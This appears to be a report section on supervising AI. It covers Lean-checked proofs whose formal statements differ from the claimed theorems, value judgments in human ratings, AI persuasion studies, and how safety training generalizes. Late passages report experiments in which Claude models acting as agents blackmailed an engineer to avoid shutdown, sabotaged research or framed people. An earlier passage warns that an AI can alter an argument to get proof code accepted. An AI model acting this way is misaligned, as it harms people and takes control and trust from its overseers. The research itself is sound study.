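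Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a flawed formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered statement in effect requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the target be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 + 3 passes for a target of 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. It passes for every larger even number too. The proof of the altered statement passed all six kernel checks. A separate calculation on 999,998 even numbers showed that 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for all of them except 6.

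The best count so far of how often this happens comes from Xena, where Buzzard examined 290 of OpenAI's results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard does not suspect deception. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume Lean had checked the main result.

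Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. This reasoning does not help when a mistake makes a statement easier to prove.

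Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, are more pessimistic. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. They also examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite. They found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, and they warn that an AI can change an argument's meaning to get the code accepted.

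Their theorem rules out a method that would work for all mathematical texts, but a specialist may still be able to check one short statement. The mismatch they found also matters less for certifying a theorem than for learning from the paper, because if the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts some proof of it, the theorem is true even if the written argument contains a mistake. People who want to reuse that argument still have to check it.

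### Why most work has no such specification

The three mathematical problems were unusually easy to supervise because people had stated them precisely years before any AI tried to solve them. Specialists had studied the problems and knew what an answer would imply, and the model that wrote the proof had no part in defining them. Aaronson describes the researchers AI had overtaken as those who cared about "solving crisply-stated problems". A company that asks a model to write a program, its specification and a proof that they agree lacks these safeguards. If the model misunderstood the request, the program and specification may contain the same mistake, and the proof would still be valid.

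People can write good specifications for some other work, including compilers, encryption and parts of the scheduling program from the start of this report. A computer could prove that the program never puts a driver on two routes at once. But someone at the depot would have to list the other rules, and drivers often follow rules that nobody has written down. Proof checkers cover only a small share of requests, because for most requests a complete specification would take more time and skill to write than the rater has.

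Many questions also depend on facts outside the formal system. A proof that a program is safe assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Lean could check every step of the theorems about debate, but those theorems assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether real judges come close enough to that.

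## The objection that value judgments still depend on people

Many of the ratings that train language models involve value judgments, which are judgments about what is better or what matters that facts alone do not settle. The main objection in principle to relying on tools is that people will still have to make these judgments. For example, a proof checker could confirm that the depot's scheduling program never puts a driver on two routes at once, but it could not determine whether free weekends should go to the drivers with the longest service or to those with young children.

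Several arguments support the objection, and a reply to one may not answer the others. People are by definition the standard for their own preferences. When informed people disagree about values, nothing outside their opinions can test who is right. An assistant that explains a choice may change what the rater wants. New situations also raise questions that nobody has thought about yet.

### A choice that four correct numbers do not settle

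Suppose a patient asks a model whether to have an operation. Of similar patients who have it, 90% are alive a year later and 40% are living independently. Of those who decline it, 75% are alive and 65% are living independently. If w is the weight the patient gives to survival and 1 − w the weight given to independence, then

value of operating = 0.90w + 0.40(1 − w)

value of declining = 0.75w + 0.65(1 − w).

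The operation raises survival by 0.15 and lowers independence by 0.25, so the two options are equal when 0.15w = 0.25(1 − w), which gives w = 0.625.

| Weight on survival | Value of operating | Value of declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Decline |
| 0.625 | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Operate |

An assistant with a search engine could check all four percentages against published trials, but it could not find the weight there. Two patients could agree on every figure, choose differently and both be right. Few real patients think in weights. They also care about more than two outcomes, but each extra outcome would only add another weight.

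Suppose a rater has to compare two answers to this patient's question. If one gives the survival rate without surgery as 85%, the rater can find the mistake with a search. But if both have the figures right, and one recommends the operation while the other advises against it, a search won't help the rater decide which is better for a patient whose priorities the rater doesn't know. A third answer might set out both options and ask what matters most to the patient. Many raters would prefer it, but that preference is also a value judgment about how far a model should steer the people it advises.

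### Whose preferences a rating measures

The patient might misremember a figure or wrongly predict how it would feel to need daily care, but nobody else has a better claim to say how much independence matters to them.

Special authority over value judgments belongs to the people whose preferences are at stake, not to paid raters. Those people usually do not take part in the rating. A paid rater who decides which answer a patient would prefer is guessing about a stranger, just as an AI rater would be, and which of them guesses better is a factual question.

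Standard training also treats raters who want something different as if they had made a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer that recommends the operation. The Bradley-Terry formula scores that answer about 0.4 points higher, whether the other 40% misread the figures or understood them and cared more about independence. The model has learned the right answer from noisy labels if the 40% misread the figures, but if they had different priorities and patients are similarly divided, it has learned to give 40% of patients the wrong advice.

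Such differences are common on moral and political subjects. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, along with their ratings of the responses. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. A developer who hires raters from one country therefore determines, perhaps unintentionally, whose preferences the model will learn.

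### No outside check

Jain and colleagues suggest that there may already be no good way to obtain reference labels for moral reasoning, and Findeis and colleagues mention political preferences as an area of known disagreement. Both studies used questions with settled answers, so this objection does not apply to the judgments on which they found gains.

Nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2035, but researchers can test the forecaster's method on questions that have since been settled. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that ethics has no similar test. Researchers can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but this doesn't show that the later view is correct.

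Reward accuracy is then no longer a single number, because two judges could both be fully informed about the operation, think carefully and still disagree. Anyone measuring how an assistant affects the accuracy of such ratings would first have to say whose verdict counts.

### Assistants that change what people want

If raters get a factual question wrong because they relied too much on an assistant, someone can later show the error. Influence over values is harder to detect. Suppose the patient starts with a weight of 0.60 on survival, and a conversation with an assistant raises it to 0.65. The better choice changes from declining the operation to having it, though all four percentages are still correct. The patient now sincerely prefers the operation, so a fact checker would find no error, and the patient might rate the conversation highly in a satisfaction survey.

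Experiments show that language models can shift people's judgments in this way. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice still influenced participants, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect on them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that favored one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

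The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), in which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A fact-checking tool could remove the false claims, but it could not flag a selection of true claims that all favored one side.

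Changing someone's mind is not always wrong. A patient who learns what daily care involves may value independence more or less than before, and most people would call that good advice. Carlsmith thinks philosophers have a poor understanding of where advice ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. Advanced AI could also predict people's reactions far better than advertisers or teachers can.

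Asking people what they would accept may not resolve the difficulty. Suppose an assistant can predict that the patient will choose the operation if told that 90 in 100 patients survive, and will decline if told that 10 in 100 die. Both statements are true, and the assistant has to use some wording, so it will influence the answer either way. Carlsmith makes the general point that if a system can predict that one presentation will lead to answer A and another to answer B, it cannot get a neutral ruling by asking.

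In the DeepMind experiments, showing evidence without a verdict avoided over-reliance. Doing the same here might leave more of the weighing to the patient, though the assistant would still choose which evidence to show.

### Questions that people have not answered yet

Raters can report a preference only if they have one. Suppose a care home wants to let residents with dementia talk to an AI that imitates a dead spouse. Raters could give a first reaction, but few have considered the question, and existing rules about honesty and consent were written for other situations. Jain and colleagues expect AI to become good at predicting what people want in unfamiliar situations, but they doubt it could do so in completely new ones without consulting anyone. They add that human values keep changing, so a model trained on today's ratings would gradually become outdated.

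Carlsmith describes philosophy as partly a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People are confident using a word such as "honest" in the situations where they learned it, and less so elsewhere. One of his examples is whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. People who start from the same moral practices can extend them to this case in different ways, and there may be no fact about which extension is correct.

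Consulting people also becomes harder as AI takes on more difficult decisions. A person may not understand the situation, or there may not be time to ask. Carlsmith imagines a superintelligence that has to decide whether a complicated interaction with a million bots counts as manipulation, and cannot explain the case to any human. In such a case, people would have trouble both checking the technical work and judging the values involved.

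### How much of the disagreement is factual

One reply is that many disputes that look like conflicts of values depend partly on facts. In the operation example, suppose a better study finds that 80% of patients who decline the operation survive the year, rather than 75%. The operation's advantage on survival falls to 0.10, and the weight at which the options are equal rises from 0.625 to about 0.71 (0.25/0.35). A patient with a weight of 0.65 should now decline the operation, though their values haven't changed. The correction doesn't change the choice for a patient with a weight of 0.9.

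The debate experiment on COVID-19 supports this reply, because people with opposing views of the pandemic judged individual claims more accurately after a debate. People who disagree about lockdowns might still disagree after settling how well masks work, but they would have less to argue about.

It is less clear how much of a typical rating can be settled with tools. Findeis and colleagues' system used no tool on most general conversation and safety questions. Value judgments are only one possible reason, since some answers, such as jokes, also contain little to look up. Using a tool can also hide the value judgment, as when the system fact-checked answers to a dangerous request.

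Fact-checking also involves some judgment about which facts matter most. Findeis and colleagues removed SAFE's relevance check and left that judgment to the model that gives the final verdict. Counting errors would not show that an answer with a wrong street name may be better than one that omits a drug's main side effect.

### Predicting what people would say

Another reply is that people set the standard but don't need to do the rating. If a model can predict people's judgments accurately, it could apply their values to far more cases than they have time to consider.

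The best evidence for this is *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers combined 37 kinds of behavior with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each scenario, and the researchers measured how far its estimates and each person's own ratings were from the true averages. GPT-4.5 came closer than all 555 people. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, like the people's ratings, it still came closer than 553 of the 555 people. Three later models did better than 96.0% to 98.7% of participants.

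The comparison favors the models, because they predicted the average while people gave their own opinions. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the typical standard error of 0.32 implies that their ratings had a standard deviation of about two points (0.32 × √40). A participant could therefore easily be more than a point from the average without making a mistake. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a norm they think others share. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for questions on which people know they hold a minority view.

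The models also made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 for reading in church, where the true average was 6.4, and 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, where it was 7.7. Different models' errors were correlated, so a panel of them would have repeated some of these mistakes. In January 2023, the survey measured Americans' quick reactions to everyday behavior. A careful rating of a hard case should reflect what people would think after learning more or discussing the question, which the survey did not measure.

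Predicting one person's preference is harder than predicting an average. AI raters were often wrong about which of two websites a user had preferred, even after trying out both. In the operation example, suppose a model estimates that 70% of similar patients put a weight above 0.625 on survival. If it recommends the operation to everyone, it will be wrong for 30% of them even if the estimate is exact. Asking each patient a question or two would probably help more than better statistics.

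A model could therefore replace a hired stranger in estimating common opinion on familiar matters, and may already do it better. This does not show that it can replace the patient or supply an opinion that people have not yet formed.

### Putting the values in writing

Developers can also ask people for general rules instead of individual ratings. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles, and an AI rater uses the principles to compare answers. Anthropic's long constitution for its Claude models now describes how they should behave and why. Jain and colleagues note that people still have to write the rules.

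OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies the same idea to medical advice. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In the operation example, a physician might give five points for stating both survival rates and seven for asking about the patient's priorities. Those points express the physician's judgment of what matters, and the grading model doesn't choose them.

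Having people write principles instead of judging individual answers has advantages. A group that writes a principle once can spend weeks on it, consult specialists and publish the result for criticism, while a rater may have ten minutes and leave no explanation. Tools can then settle more of the remaining questions, because whether an answer gives both survival rates is a matter of fact.

But written principles, like other specifications, can leave out something people wanted. They also conflict with each other, as a rule to respect patients' choices and a rule to protect their lives do when a patient is about to decline the operation for a poor reason. Someone then has to decide how poor the reason must be to justify overriding the patient's choice. If an AI rater decides, it makes a value judgment that the people who wrote the rules left open. Several AI raters might also agree only because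 they read a vague rule the same way.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the document's contents can matter a great deal. They trained models on synthetic documents about a written specification of intended behavior before the usual training on examples. Two models that then received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had learned about first. A limited set of examples is compatible with many principles, and the document influences which of them a model learns. The people who write the document therefore have more influence than a similar number of raters, so it matters more who they are.

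### Whether people can be wrong about values

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some moral claims are true whatever anyone prefers, and the seriousness of the objection depends on the answer. If moral realists are right that such truths exist, many people can be wrong in the same direction. Most raters in a slave-owning society might have approved of an answer that defended slavery, and asking more raters would only have made the result look more certain. Unaided human judgment would then be an unsafe standard, and an AI could in principle know better. But people would have no independent way to tell whether the AI had found a moral truth or made a persuasive mistake.

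Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. On their view, accurate feedback can only mean feedback faithful to someone's values, so a developer has to decide whose. The patient's values are the obvious choice for the operation, but the choice is much less obvious for a model that advises a government on how to divide a health budget, or for the care home, where residents, relatives and staff may all want different things.

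Anti-realists can still say that a person is wrong by their own standards. Philosophers often test a principle against their intuitions about particular cases and revise whichever they find less convincing until the two fit together, a result they call reflective equilibrium. Someone who thinks eating meat is acceptable might conclude after such reflection that it isn't. So for realists and anti-realists alike, a rater's first reaction is not the final standard. But people who reflect carefully may still reach different conclusions, so reflection doesn't remove the need to decide whose values count.

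Carlsmith's proposal leaves the dispute about realism open. He wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", meaning reasoning that people would endorse on reflection. He divides the task into capability and disposition. A sufficiently advanced AI will probably be able to reason this way, because it will know how people extend their concepts. The harder part is making sure that it does. If human ethics depends on particular features of human psychology, an AI has no reason to arrive at it independently, though it might arrive at mathematics that way. Carlsmith compares teaching the AI to raising someone in a culture.

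Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy needs no physical experiments, so it could proceed quickly. Superintelligent systems could devise clever ways to produce philosophically competent AI. And an AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows people to know things about philosophy. These are mainly reasons to expect that AI will be capable of philosophy, and they are less help to a supervisor who has to decide whether a particular piece of moral reasoning is good.

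Some researchers already trust a model's values about as much as an ordinary person's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew more and had reflected further. The author calls the choice "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, but remains very worried about future models. This is an informed impression of one model, and nobody knows how to carry out the comparison in practice.

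Carlsmith also thinks that people exaggerate how much philosophy AI safety requires. Recognizing that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives takes no subtle theory. People constantly get smaller ethical questions wrong and can usually correct their mistakes later. An AI that is unsure can often ask. He would first build systems that reliably avoid obviously dangerous behavior, then use their help with the harder questions. He makes an exception for manipulation, because any AI advanced enough to help would already be able to manipulate the people it was helping.

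### How far trained values carry

If people cannot judge every new case, developers need the values a model learns in familiar cases to carry over to new ones. There is some reason to expect that they will. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that training on human writing makes human concepts such as goodness available to a model from the start, and that models have so far generalized reasonably, though imperfectly.

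In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which Anthropic's safety training failed to carry over to new situations. Nearly all the safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations. When researchers placed the models in fictional situations as agents that could send emails and take other actions, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had left a gap, which the models filled with behavior learned from their initial training text, probably including science fiction about AI.

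They then compared ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved on average across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
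| More dilemmas with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice conversations matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the text, although in them the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. They also led to better results on a broader automated audit of the model's behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

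Much of the improvement came from written principles. For the advice conversations, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail.

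Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the preference model that scores answers in Anthropic's ordinary training to select good examples of how to handle the dilemmas. This worked even less well than selecting examples in which the AI had simply avoided the bad action. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognizing appropriate behavior in this setting. A learned reward that works well in conversation can therefore be a poor guide when a model acts as an agent.

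Kutasov and colleagues say their tests cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. They do not claim their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards. The trained models also gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", which suggests that the models had not fully adopted the values they could describe.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalized poorly. Their successes show that better results are possible, but developers still have to test whether a particular kind of training generalizes.

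Almost everyone agrees that blackmail and framing people for crimes are wrong, so these experiments test whether a model keeps to shared values in an unfamiliar setting, not how it would settle the care home's question, which has no agreed answer to grade it against. Carlsmith suggests that people could judge how an AI reasons about such questions even when they cannot judge its conclusion. This may become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model does that, supervisors would need to examine its internal activity to learn how it weighed one value against another.
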